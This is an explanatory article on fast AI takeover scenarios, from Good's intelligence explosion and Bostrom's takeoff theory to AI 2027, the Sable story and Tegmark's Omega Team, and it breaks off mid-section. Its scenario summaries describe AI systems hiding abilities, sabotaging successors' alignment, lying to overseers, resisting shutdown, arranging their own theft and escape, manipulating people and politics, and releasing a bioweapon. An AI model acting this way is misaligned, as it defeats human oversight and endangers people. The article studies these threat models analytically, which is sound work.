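# Fast-takeover scenarios in which one AI developer gains dominant economic power

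## The scenario in outline

Fast-takeover scenarios are stories set in the near future in which one company builds an AI system that improves much faster than anyone else's and makes an enormous amount of money with it. By the end, either the company's leaders or the AI itself rules the world. Novelists, physicists and forecasters have all written such scenarios. The physicist Max Tegmark imagined a secretive "Omega Team" that starts by earning money online, while *AI 2027* places its company in a race between the United States and China. Each scenario describes in detail how one possible future could unfold, but its author does not necessarily think it likely.

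In these scenarios, "takeover" means that one actor, human or AI, gains control over the world's main decisions and nobody else can undo it afterwards. A company that bullies a regulator or corners a market has not taken over in this sense.

Without the names and dates, the story comes down to six steps:

1. An AI system improves quickly inside one developer, meaning the company or team that builds the system and decides what to do with it.
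2. The AI earns money, far more than an ordinary successful product does.
3. The developer's lead over its rivals grows.
4. Outsiders do not notice, or they notice and cannot respond in time.
5. Someone keeps command of the AI. (If nobody does, the AI acts on its own account and the story goes on with a different ruler.)
6. Wealth becomes political control.

Each step can fail separately. A system may become very good at mathematics but sell poorly. A developer may earn a fortune while rivals copy its methods within months. A government may learn of the project late but still send law enforcement to the data centre. A very rich developer with a perfectly obedient AI may still have to pay taxes and obey court rulings.

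A long chain of events is also less likely than it seems when read as a story. If each step had an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole chain would have a chance of about 26%. The 80% is only an illustration, and some steps make others easier, since money buys computer chips and chips speed up AI research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, models two such loops. In one, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. In the other, higher output pays for further research. Evidence for the first step is therefore partly evidence for the second and third. Each step is examined in the sections that follow.

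### The intelligence explosion

The idea behind the first step comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good predicted an "explosion" once people had built a machine good enough to design a better one. His better-known version appeared in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most later writers date it to 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Many people now call it the singularity, as Chalmers notes in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis that starts from Good's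 passage.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The talk transcript *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* gives this condition in full, but it is often left out. For example, organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* has the sentence without it, along with Good's guess that the machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. That guess was wrong, but the argument does not depend on the date.

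The argument leaves open how much better each machine is than the last, and how long each round takes. If the first round adds 10 points of ability, the second 5, the third 2.5 and so on, the gains continue forever but never total more than 20 points. If every round instead doubles ability and takes a year, growth is exponential, but ability is still finite at any given date. For it to become infinite by a particular date, the rounds also have to get shorter. If the first takes a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into two years.

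Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that earlier modelling neglected it. He shows that growth can approach infinity in finite time only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but remains finite at any given time. The term "explosion" therefore covers several different growth curves, and a scenario that needs the most extreme one must also assume this rapid fall in generation time.

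An intelligence explosion is no longer a marginal topic, and the people best placed to attempt one are thinking about it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, lists among its authors Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, alongside the academic researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes AI companies and investors organising around the possibility that the self-improvement loop is starting to close, among them a start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, that has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. This interest does not show that an explosion will happen.

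### Fast and slow takeoff

"Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond any human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the debate much of its vocabulary, classified takeoffs by length. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a reading-group guide to the book, says that on his scale a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Few people have kept to those numbers. The reference entry *AI Takeoff*, for instance, gives years or decades for a "soft" takeoff. In the takeover stories, "fast" generally means days to months and "slow" means years to decades.

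Bostrom's reasoning about speed starts from an equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise after AI reached human level, because investors would put in much more money and the AI would start to do the work itself. He expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall, so progress would speed up. The key moment in his account is the "crossover", after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement.

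Grace doubted that this was enough. She imagined Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the company saves 0.05% of its work time and its next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast, which is a very weak feedback loop. A project reaches crossover only when it supplies most of what it needs for its own improvement, and hardly any organisation comes close. A commenter on her post made the related point that projects often receive more effort without coming to rival the rest of the world. The economist Robin Hanson has argued similarly against Bostrom for years.

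Takeoff speed matters to the scenario mostly because it affects the third and fourth steps. A twenty-year takeoff gives competitors time to copy the leading developer and parliaments time to legislate, while a two-month takeoff gives them almost none.

### Decisive advantage, singleton, multipolar world

Bostrom calls a sufficiently large lead a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning superiority, in technology or otherwise, that would allow an actor to achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the advantage is relative to its time, so a weapon that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. It also cautions that domination may be much harder than destruction. An actor that can wreck civilisation cannot necessarily run it, or protect itself from everyone else while it tries.

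Historical comparisons are only rough. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, where a few hundred men with better technology defeated millions. Others replied that disease did much of the killing and that local rebels joined the Spaniards in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, answered that an AI would find local allies too. It might advise one side in a human war and end up in charge. His reply makes the example more useful, but on his account the advantage comes largely from exploiting other people's conflicts.

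Using such an advantage, rather than merely having it, may lead to a *singleton*. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. The definition is deliberately broad and includes a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine. A singleton could arise without any takeover, for example as a republic that all countries joined by treaty and whose citizens could vote its government out.

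Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton, a world with one ruler, will eventually form. He sees benefits in one, chiefly an end to arms races, but worries that if it went bad, there would be no other countries to limit the harm. When a single state goes wrong, neighbours can intervene, people can leave, and more successful countries can show what a better system looks like.

People who hold a decisive advantage might decline to use it, partly because they dislike betting everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argues that many of the factors that restrain people in this position do not apply to artificial systems. An AI with no particular fear of loss, for example, might take the bet.

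The AI industry in late 2026 looks *multipolar* at the top, meaning that several actors hold comparable AI, at least judging by released products. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, an issue of his newsletter, put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's newest Claude Fable model on one index of capabilities and three points behind it on another. Anyone proposing a fast takeover has to explain how the world would get from there to a single leader.

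### Who rules at the end

Stories of AI takeover often blur two endings. In a human-led takeover, people rule through an obedient AI. They might be a chief executive, a faction inside the company, or officials who have taken the company over. In an AI-led takeover, the AI itself rules, usually because it is *misaligned*, meaning it pursues goals other than those its developer intended, and has become too powerful to stop by the time anyone finds out.

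In 1959, Good wrote that the intelligence explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He said the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, but he did not discuss which human beings they should serve.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion along much the same line. Followers of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor with superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Followers of the "extinction doctrine" largely agree about the pace and the power, but they expect humanity to lose control of the AI. The two groups therefore disagree about the fifth step of the chain, whether the operators can keep the system under their control. Followers of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to do a large share of human work without giving any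 one actor the means to defeat all others, so in their view the chain stops before anyone takes over.

Writers blur the endings partly because the two stories look alike for most of their length. In both, revenue climbs, products improve and the AI does as its owners ask. Amadori and colleagues mention an AI that cooperates at first and then turns on its makers, who until then would believe they were in the human-led version. Their survey also includes a slower possibility, in which people hand over one economic or political function after another until little is left for them to decide. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, expressed a similar concern in late 2026 when he wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

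The distinction between AI-led and human-led takeovers matters because their defences conflict. The natural defence against an AI-led takeover is a more obedient AI, but that would make a human-led takeover easier, because the owner needs an AI that carries out any order. The defence against a human-led takeover is to limit who may give the AI orders and what those orders may be.

### Companies, countries and market share

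Writers also blur the distinction between a company that dominates and a country that does. A company, however rich, starts out under some government's laws, while a powerful country makes its own. In a company town, a mining company may pay the wages, own the houses and run the only shop, but a miner with a grievance can still go to a judge the company does not employ. A small state that buys its fuel, grain and electricity from one large neighbour has no comparable authority to appeal to.

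A company would also start with a much smaller share of world output than the United States. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the US share at about 25% and considers it plausible that a lead in AI could raise it above half. Forethought argues that to outgrow the world, a company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI and then more than half of the world's physical capital (factories, machines, buildings), without the government stepping in.

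The second requirement is harder to meet. Forethought estimates the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought thinks monthly doubling is unlikely soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the work people do, and estimates a doubling time of about a year for that period. The same growth would then take nine years, which is a long time to hold a monopoly that competitors are trying to break. In a later note in the essay, Forethought raises the odds somewhat because the company might have much stronger AI by then. It concludes that one company outgrowing the world is plausible but unlikely.

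Economic dominance means that one actor commands so much income and productive capacity that everyone else together cannot compete with it. The rest of the world would depend on that actor as a company town depends on its mine, but with nowhere else to go. This is much more than a large market share. Google handles most of the world's web searches, but it cannot outbid the rest of the world for steel, land or soldiers. In *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money and power?*, published on Noahpinion, the economics blogger Noah Smith wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to dominate the business of making and renting out AI models. That is a share of one industry, and he acknowledged that it might not last if Google and the Chinese developers catch up.

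In the discussion under Grace's second post, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times as productive would still account for only a modest fraction of world output. With a 1,000-fold gain, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. Another commenter objected that nobody needs half of the economy to dominate the world, since a well-chosen part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, would be enough. That is fair, but it describes a military takeover rather than an economic one.

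### Why the story runs through the economy

Some scenarios give the developer an army, but a takeover through economic power doesn't require a war. Forethought observes that a country could outgrow the others without acting aggressively towards them or breaking any international norm. Every step can also be legal, including selling software, buying chips, hiring lobbyists, acquiring competitors with a regulator's consent and fighting antitrust cases in court. If the developer never does anything flagrant, governments may never have an obvious reason to act.

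AI companies already sell AI and spend the proceeds on building better AI, so the early stages of this route also need no invented motive. The route works equally well in a scenario where an AI leads the takeover. An AI cannot hold office, but a company under its influence can sign contracts, rent computers and pay people who don't know whose plan they are serving.

A legal route to dominance would still carry risks. Forethought's list of ways in which a leading company might hold on to its monopoly includes cyberattacks on rivals as well as lobbying and buying up computing power, so the company would be tempted to break the law. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing the world's resources without serious repercussions. Forethought agrees at least that the government would have very strong national-security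 reasons to intervene, because such a company could convert its industrial capacity into military power.

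## How the story has been told in fiction and nonfiction

The oldest well-known version of the story is *R.U.R.* (1920), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek in which only one firm, Rossum's Universal Robots, knows how to make artificial workers. The play introduced the word "robot", although Čapek's robots are made of artificial flesh and pass for people.

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, a firm sells robots that cost so little to buy and feed that factories using them undersell factories with human staff. Domin, the general manager, looks forward to goods so cheap that nobody will need to work. Ten years later, human workers have rioted, governments have bought robots as soldiers, and people have stopped having children. The robots then revolt and besiege the firm, whose finance director tries to buy them off with the company's cash and dies on an electric fence. The robots kill everyone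 except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, Rossum's firm makes a fortune but never rules anything. Its finance director says that worldwide demand, not management, determines how many robots it makes. Čapek answered his London critics in 1923 by calling the play partly a comedy of science, about an invention that escapes its inventors' control, and partly a comedy of truth, in which the industrialist who wants to free people from labour and the builder who thinks labour is good for them are both right.

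Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) is told from the point of view of Underhill, a small businessman who sells rather clumsy household androids. A competitor opens in his town with humanoids that do everything better, and his business collapses. The humanoids don't charge for their work. Customers sign over their property, and the humanoids look after them for life. Their only rule is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm, but they interpret harm so broadly that people may no longer drive or use tools. Anyone who remains unhappy gets brain surgery. The inventor, who built the humanoids on a distant planet and regrets it, tries and fails to destroy the machine that controls them.

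In Williamson's story, people transfer their property voluntarily, and the humanoids advertise the arrangement. The humanoids also follow their inventor's instructions. Williamson later connected the story with the atomic bomb and the fear that well-meant inventions might end in disaster.

### Software with a budget

Later novelists replaced the factory with a program. In Daniel Suarez's *Daemon* (2006), a rich game designer dies, and software that has been monitoring the news for his obituary starts to carry out his plans. It breaks into companies' networks and forces their managers to cooperate or lose their data. It uses the money and access it gains to recruit human helpers, many of whom never see the whole plan. The program is not especially intelligent and does not improve itself. It follows branching instructions that the designer wrote before he died. In talks about the book, Suarez,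 a former software consultant, warned against letting simple automated programs make society's decisions.

William Hertling's novel *Avogadro Corp: The Singularity Is Closer Than It Appears* (2011) takes place inside a large internet company much like Google. Two engineers build a tool that rewrites employees' emails to make them more persuasive. One of them fears that management will cancel the tool because it needs too many servers, so he secretly instructs it to promote its own project. The tool then edits emails so that managers approve more servers, staff and contractors. At first it earns no money and doesn't need to, because it can spend the company's budget by changing what people believe their colleagues have asked for. The engineers try to shut it down and fail.

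Gwern Branwen's short story "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" (2022) falls just outside this group because its AI escapes from a technology company and wins by hacking, with stolen cryptocurrency playing only a small part. Its format still matters here because Gwern linked the steps of the plot to published machine-learning research, so readers could look up any step they doubted.

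### Bostrom's phases

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a work of philosophy, contains a takeover scenario in four phases. In the first, human programmers do most of the work of improving an AI. In the second, the AI becomes better at that work than they are and improves itself. In the third, it secretly plans and gathers resources, hiding some of its abilities while appearing to cooperate. In the fourth, it no longer needs to hide, and it may kill people directly or use up what they need to live.

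Money enters Bostrom's scenario in the third phase. He lists economic productivity as one of six "superpowers" an AI might have, alongside abilities such as hacking and persuasion. An economically productive AI could earn enough to pay for computers and services, and the money would not have to pass through its developer's accounts. Bostrom names no company and gives no dates. He offers the scenario as an illustration and warns that a superintelligent AI would probably find a better plan than any person could.

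Other writers added details that Bostrom had left out. Tegmark gave his Omega Team a business plan in *Life 3.0* (2017), and Leopold Aschenbrenner gave dates in *Situational Awareness* (2024), arguing that larger computers and better algorithms would produce AGI between 2027 and 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls *AI 2027* the most detailed public statement of this position.

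### *AI 2027* up to the vote

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story month by month, with footnotes and separate forecasts supporting its numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo started the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, after leaving OpenAI.

Kokotajlo had tried the format before in his 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like," which described the next five years of AI. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander praises the post's accuracy and lists some misses, though he also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so his praise is not independent. Kokotajlo had expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI victory over people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

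The team wrote each period by asking what would happen next, and they started over many times. They finished the darker of the two endings first and then added a more hopeful one. They regard the story up to the end of 2026 as better grounded than the rest. They think events in 2027 could plausibly move up to five times faster or slower.

The scenario begins as an ordinary commercial race, led by a fictional company called OpenBrain. By late 2025 OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on data centres, and its competitors are three to nine months behind. It concentrates on AI that can automate AI research, so that its own research goes faster. Early in 2026, several public models catch up with OpenBrain's older one, and it responds by releasing Agent-1, which it has been using internally. Late that year, with competitors closing in again, it releases a version of Agent-1 that costs a tenth as much.

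In AI 2027, the Chinese government begins to pool the country's researchers and chips in a single effort led by a company called DeepCent. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power and is roughly six months behind the leading American company.

In January 2027 OpenBrain stops releasing its best system and uses Agent-2 only within the company. About 200 OpenBrain employees, 50 officials and several Chinese spies know what it can do. In February China steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. DeepCent now has Agent-2 too, but far fewer chips than OpenBrain to run it on.

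Competitors in the United States fall further behind. In July they release systems close to what OpenBrain had in January and call for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but by then OpenBrain has the President's support. It announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a small version of Agent-3, which outperforms the typical OpenBrain employee. Companies almost stop hiring programmers, and 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain.

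In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain in August, compared with six the year before. But the two-month lead is worth more than the old six-month one because OpenBrain now gets much more done in a month. *AI 2027* estimates that by September, OpenBrain's AI makes about a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every week.

That AI, Agent-4, is misaligned and secretly plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company. The safety team finds signs of sabotage and asks management to stop using Agent-4. In October somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, Congress sends subpoenas, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee with OpenBrain to decide what to do.

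### The government's part

The US government is involved long before that committee exists. The Department of Defense begins to hire OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber work, data analysis and research. OpenBrain briefs officials on Agent-2 in February 2027, partly because the executive branch is the only body that could still stop the company. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that they leave out Congress and the courts because both are too slow and too far removed from events.

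A cabinet member suggests nationalising OpenBrain. The President's advisers from the technology industry reply that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he settles for stricter security. After the theft, soldiers and intelligence officers join the company's security team. By August the White House has a plan to seize the computers of OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. In October officials consider replacing the chief executive but back down when employees protest.

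In *AI 2027*, US officials protect OpenBrain because they fear China, so the company never has to outwit the state or outgrow it. For most of the story, the officials' help matters more to OpenBrain than anything it sells.

### OpenBrain's money

The business side of the scenario is in its footnotes and supplements. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* starts from OpenAI's revenue, about $1 billion in 2023 and $4 billion in 2024, and assumes that growth slows only gradually. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group's review of its own predictions, gives further figures, including the company's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year). The figures for October 2027 come from a panel beside the text on the scenario's website.

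| Year in the story | Revenue for the year | Run rate | Cost of computing | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $14 billion | $18 billion | $16 billion | $500 billion in June, $1 trillion later |
| 2026 | $45 billion | $55 billion | $40 billion | $2.5 trillion |
| 2027 | $140 billion | $191 billion in October | $100 billion | $8 trillion in October |
| 2028 | not given | not given | not given | $10 trillion in February |

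In 2025 OpenBrain spends more on computing than it earns. By 2027 its revenue exceeds its computing costs by $40 billion, before other expenses. OpenBrain can put that money back into chips and research, which is how its lead is meant to grow.

FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025) explains where the money could come from. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote parts of the scenario, asked how OpenAI could reach a run rate of $100 billion by mid-2027, starting from about $7 billion. Consumer subscriptions would bring in $14.5 billion and software that assists office workers $17.4 billion. The largest part by far, $62.6 billion, would come from agents, programs that do the work of customer-service staff, engineers or researchers with little supervision. Agents brought in about $0.5 billion at the start of 2025. (The three items add up to $94.5 billion, slightly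 less than the $99 billion that FutureSearch gives as its total.)

Much like OpenBrain, the fictional AI developer in *AI 2027*, Rossum's firm in the play *R.U.R.* sold artificial workers for less than people cost. FutureSearch concluded that $100 billion in annual revenue was plausible for OpenBrain if agents became reliable enough. But it started from that target and worked backwards, so its breakdown shows what would have to happen for OpenBrain to become this rich, rather than predicting that it will.

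OpenBrain's revenue of $140 billion a year in 2027 would not make it economically dominant. That is little more than a thousandth of the world economy, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in $350 billion in 2024.

The valuation matters more to the plot. In 2026 and 2027, investors value OpenBrain at more than 40 times its annualized revenue because they expect much larger profits later. In the hopeful ending, OpenBrain starts using its shares in February 2028 to buy car factories and convert them to make robots. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that a fraction of a percent of its equity would pay for the factories it needs; at a $10 trillion valuation, half a percent is $50 billion. A company in this position can buy industrial capacity long before it has earned enough to pay for it, as long as investors remain confident in the company.

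The AI Futures Project also concedes that having a single leading company in its forecast is partly a simplification. The group modelled one company because it expected a lead to compound, but it calls this one of the more uncertain parts of the forecast and says the figures could represent any of the top one to three developers.

### Two endings

The Oversight Committee votes six to four, and the story splits according to which side wins.

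In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. Within weeks, Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4. By December 2027, senior officials and members of Congress consult Agent-5 for hours a day, and it trades favours and shapes its advice to suit its own plans. *AI 2027* describes that month as probably the last in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control.

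The economic boom comes afterwards, in 2028, when Agent-5 goes on sale to the public and the United States and China each open special economic zones, areas with few regulations where AI directs the building of factories. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month, and most of the new factories make equipment for more factories. This robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and it grows faster by trading with the human economy. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty that serves their own interests. In 2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expansion.

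In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside experts and shuts it down once they have proof that it lied. OpenBrain then builds weaker but more transparent systems and loses its lead to DeepCent. The President restores that lead by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. He effectively closes the AGI projects of the next five largest American companies and sells most of their computers to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders go along with this in return for positions in the merged project.

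Control passes to an enlarged committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Some members daydream about taking over the world, but nobody tries. The committee makes AI advice available on equal terms to both presidential candidates, and by 2030 people live comfortably on a basic income. China's AI betrays its government in exchange for a share of the resources in space, and its help makes a bloodless coup in Beijing possible. Countries then join a world government that the United States clearly controls.

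Although this is the hopeful version, the AI Futures Project labels it "OpenBrain Committee takeover" in its summary and adds that it is not recommending it. A few people end up with power over everyone else's future and happen to use it fairly well. Investors in AI become trillionaires, but even the richest have less say than the committee, because the committee members give the AI its orders.

The authors said they wrote the scenario because few people had described a plausible path to superintelligence in concrete terms, and they hoped that people who disagreed would write their own. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for superhuman AI, but their median estimate was later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* records that the median had moved towards 2030 by 2026.

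### The Sable story

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put a shorter scenario in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). A company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, overnight on unsolved math problems, using an enormous number of chips. While reasoning about the problems, Sable concludes that it would do better without human control. Sable hides this conclusion, and once Galvanic releases the AI widely, copies working for different customers pursue the same plan.

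Sable raises money online, partly by theft, and pays people who do not know who they are working for. It then releases a virus that causes cancer. Hospitals need AI to design treatments, so governments and companies hand over more and more computing power to run it. As people die, machines take over their jobs. The disaster makes people willing to hand over these resources, so Sable does not have to outcompete anyone for them.

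For much of the story, Sable also declines to build a smarter successor because it cannot be sure it would share its goals. An AI that worries about losing control may therefore delay an intelligence explosion, which OpenBrain's managers fail to do.

Galvanic's profits play almost no part in the story, and nobody at the company comes close to ruling the world. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they cannot predict the path and that the details will be wrong. They claim to know only that people would ultimately lose to an AI much more intelligent than themselves. They wrote the book to argue for an international halt to developing such systems.

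### Two competitors one month behind

By early 2026, the AI race looked closer than in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project itself put the real gap between the top American developers at zero to two months. A variant of the scenario, written that winter in a research training programme with the group's help, makes two main changes. OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind, and Agent-4 resists attempts to shut it down. The variant keeps the 2027 dates to make the effects of those changes easier to see. It also makes some smaller changes, including a more competent government.

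Competition makes the developers less secretive. Executives argue over whether to use their chips for research or for serving customers. Those who favour serving customers win, because the first developer to reach the market attracts the revenue and investment it needs to build more data centres. AI agents spread through the economy in the spring of 2027, and both profits and unemployment rise sharply.

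Then one of NeuroMorph's agents removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. Logs show that it knew of the danger. NeuroMorph withdraws the model and raises safety's share of its computing power from 4% to 9%. NeuroMorph and Elaris are now both losing ground to OpenBrain. Elaris has chosen slower systems whose reasoning people can read. After the Agent-4 memo leaks, the two companies merge, and NeuroMorph's shareholders receive 40% of the new firm.

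Agent-4, which handles much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity, prepares for discovery by letting Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The stolen copy allies with DeepCent's AI in China. The American government has Agent-4 and Elaris's model test each other. It finds Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned and orders OpenBrain to switch it off. The President then has most of OpenBrain's computers sold to Elaris. By that time, copies of Agent-4 are running on rented and hijacked machines around the world, and it weighs killing or disempowering everyone against making a deal. The story ends with a settlement under a new AI. The settlement limits how much of space each misaligned AI may use and leaves the rest to people.

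The leading developer loses everything here within a few weeks because the government has a second company to turn to, not because a rival has a better product. In the original, officials who distrust OpenBrain have only weaker projects to fall back on, with China close behind. The close race still does not prevent an AI from gaining lasting power, because the theft and the alliance with DeepCent's AI let Agent-4 bypass every American company.

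### From satire to dated forecast

| Work | Time taken | Source of wealth | Degree of secrecy | Who ends in command | Author's stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | About ten years | Sale of artificial workers | Open business, secret recipe | Robots | A comedy of science and of conflicting truths |
| "With Folded Hands" (1947) | Days to weeks in one town | Customers' property, in return for free service | None | Humanoids, following their rule | Warning that good inventions can end badly |
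| *Daemon* (2006) | Months to years | Extortion of companies | High at first | A dead man's program | Warning about simple automated decision-makers |
| *Avogadro Corp* (2011) | Weeks to months | The employer's budget | High | An email program | To suggest that such an AI may be close |
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | No dates, fast near the end | The AI's own earnings and other resources | High until the last phase | AI | Illustration of an argument |
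| *AI 2027*, race ending | 2025 to 2030, control lost by the end of 2027 | AI agents, investors, then robot factories | High inside OpenBrain during 2027 | AI | Concrete forecast to start a debate |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | 2025 to 2030 | The same, plus competitors' computers | High, then partly public | A committee of executives and officials | To show a more hopeful path, without recommending it |
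| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Quick escape, then years | Theft, paid helpers, AI treatments | High | AI | Case for an international halt |
| Variant with close competitors (2026) | Mostly 2027 | AI agents and investors | Products public, theft hidden | A treaty-enforcing AI | To test closer competition and an AI that resists |

Readers of *AI 2027* can compare OpenBrain's revenue with a real company's accounts, as its authors have done, whereas Čapek's audience had no way to check his price for robots. Writers outside AI research have also adopted the format of a story with specific dates. The investment-research firm Citrini used it in 2026 for a story about an economic crisis.

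In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, Rossum's firm sells everything it makes. In *AI 2027*, the most important use of OpenBrain's systems is inside the company, which holds back its best ones to work on their successors. This makes secrecy more useful and sales figures a poorer guide to what the developer can do. Governments also have a larger role in *AI 2027*. In Čapek's play they buy robots from the firm, whereas the American government guards OpenBrain, obtains computers for it and finally sits on its oversight committee.

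In these plots, only Williamson's humanoids take over mainly by acquiring people's property. OpenBrain's income is still modest by the standards of the largest companies when Agent-5 gains Washington's trust in late 2027, and the giant robot economy appears only in the following year. The AI gains political influence first and then uses it to get permission for the factories, so anyone watching for a company that earns an enormous share of the world's income would notice the takeover too late.

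## Earning the first billions: the Omega Team plan

Ordinary selling plays a larger part in the prelude to Tegmark's *Life 3.0* than in any of the stories above. The Omega Team uses its AI to do small online tasks for pay, then to sell films, then inventions, and ends up running the world. *Nautilus* magazine also published the prelude as *The Last Invention of Man*. Tegmark gives the team's earnings for the first three months of the story, so readers can check whether the plan would work.

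### From a Friday morning to a world government

The Omega Team belongs to a larger company whose other employees regard its members as likeable dreamers. The team's AI, Prometheus, is still far behind people in many areas, including social skills, but they have made it extremely good at programming AI systems. At 9 a.m. on a Friday, they set it to work redesigning itself. It is slightly worse at this than they are but vastly faster, and it finishes its first redesign by 10. By 2 p.m. it has reached version 5.0, which amazes them, and by nightfall they decide it is ready to earn money.

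The team begins with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people did tiny jobs, such as transcribing a recording or describing a web page, usually for a few cents each. Prometheus can do about half of the task types acceptably. For each one, it writes a small program that does only that job, and the team runs the programs on computers rented from Amazon, using accounts in the names of invented people. Every dollar the team spends on computing brings in more than two dollars from customers, who typically pay after about eight hours. The team spends the proceeds on more computing, so its money doubles every eight hours. Its income soon reaches about $1 million a day, the most the team thinks it can earn without attracting attention.

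The team next has Prometheus make films. It watches a few hundred, at about a minute each, and reads the reviews. On Sunday night the team watches its first animated feature. Making it used most of the day's profit from Mechanical Turk. The following Friday the team opens a streaming site with three series. The first episode of each is free and the others cost 49 cents. The site takes in $10 million a day within a month, overtakes Netflix after two months and passes $100 million a day after three.

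The team spends this money on data centres and new technology. Prometheus writes research reports for human engineers at several sites, and the engineers at each site believe the reports come from colleagues at another. Within two years the engineers are making better computer hardware than anyone else, and the team keeps it all for Prometheus. Companies the team secretly owns sell its other inventions, including a battery that charges in under a minute and a very cheap solar panel. Over the following years the companies' robots replace most workers in manufacturing, transport, farming and several other industries. The companies spend a good part of their profits on community projects, which often employ the people who lost those jobs.

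Meanwhile the team has opened free news channels that carry no advertising and deliberately lose money. After about two years, when the public trusts them more than any other news source, the team starts using them to persuade people. Parties campaigning for lower taxes, smaller governments and free trade win one national election after another. The team's companies combine their community projects in a Humanitarian Alliance, which grows to have a larger budget than all governments combined and takes over most of what they used to do. A few dictators resist and fall to coups and uprisings that the team has arranged, and from then on a single power runs the planet.

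### Why the team rejects shares and computer games

Before the launch, the team compares possible businesses by their rate of return. Mechanical Turk returns 9% an hour, which a normal investor might be pleased to earn in a year.

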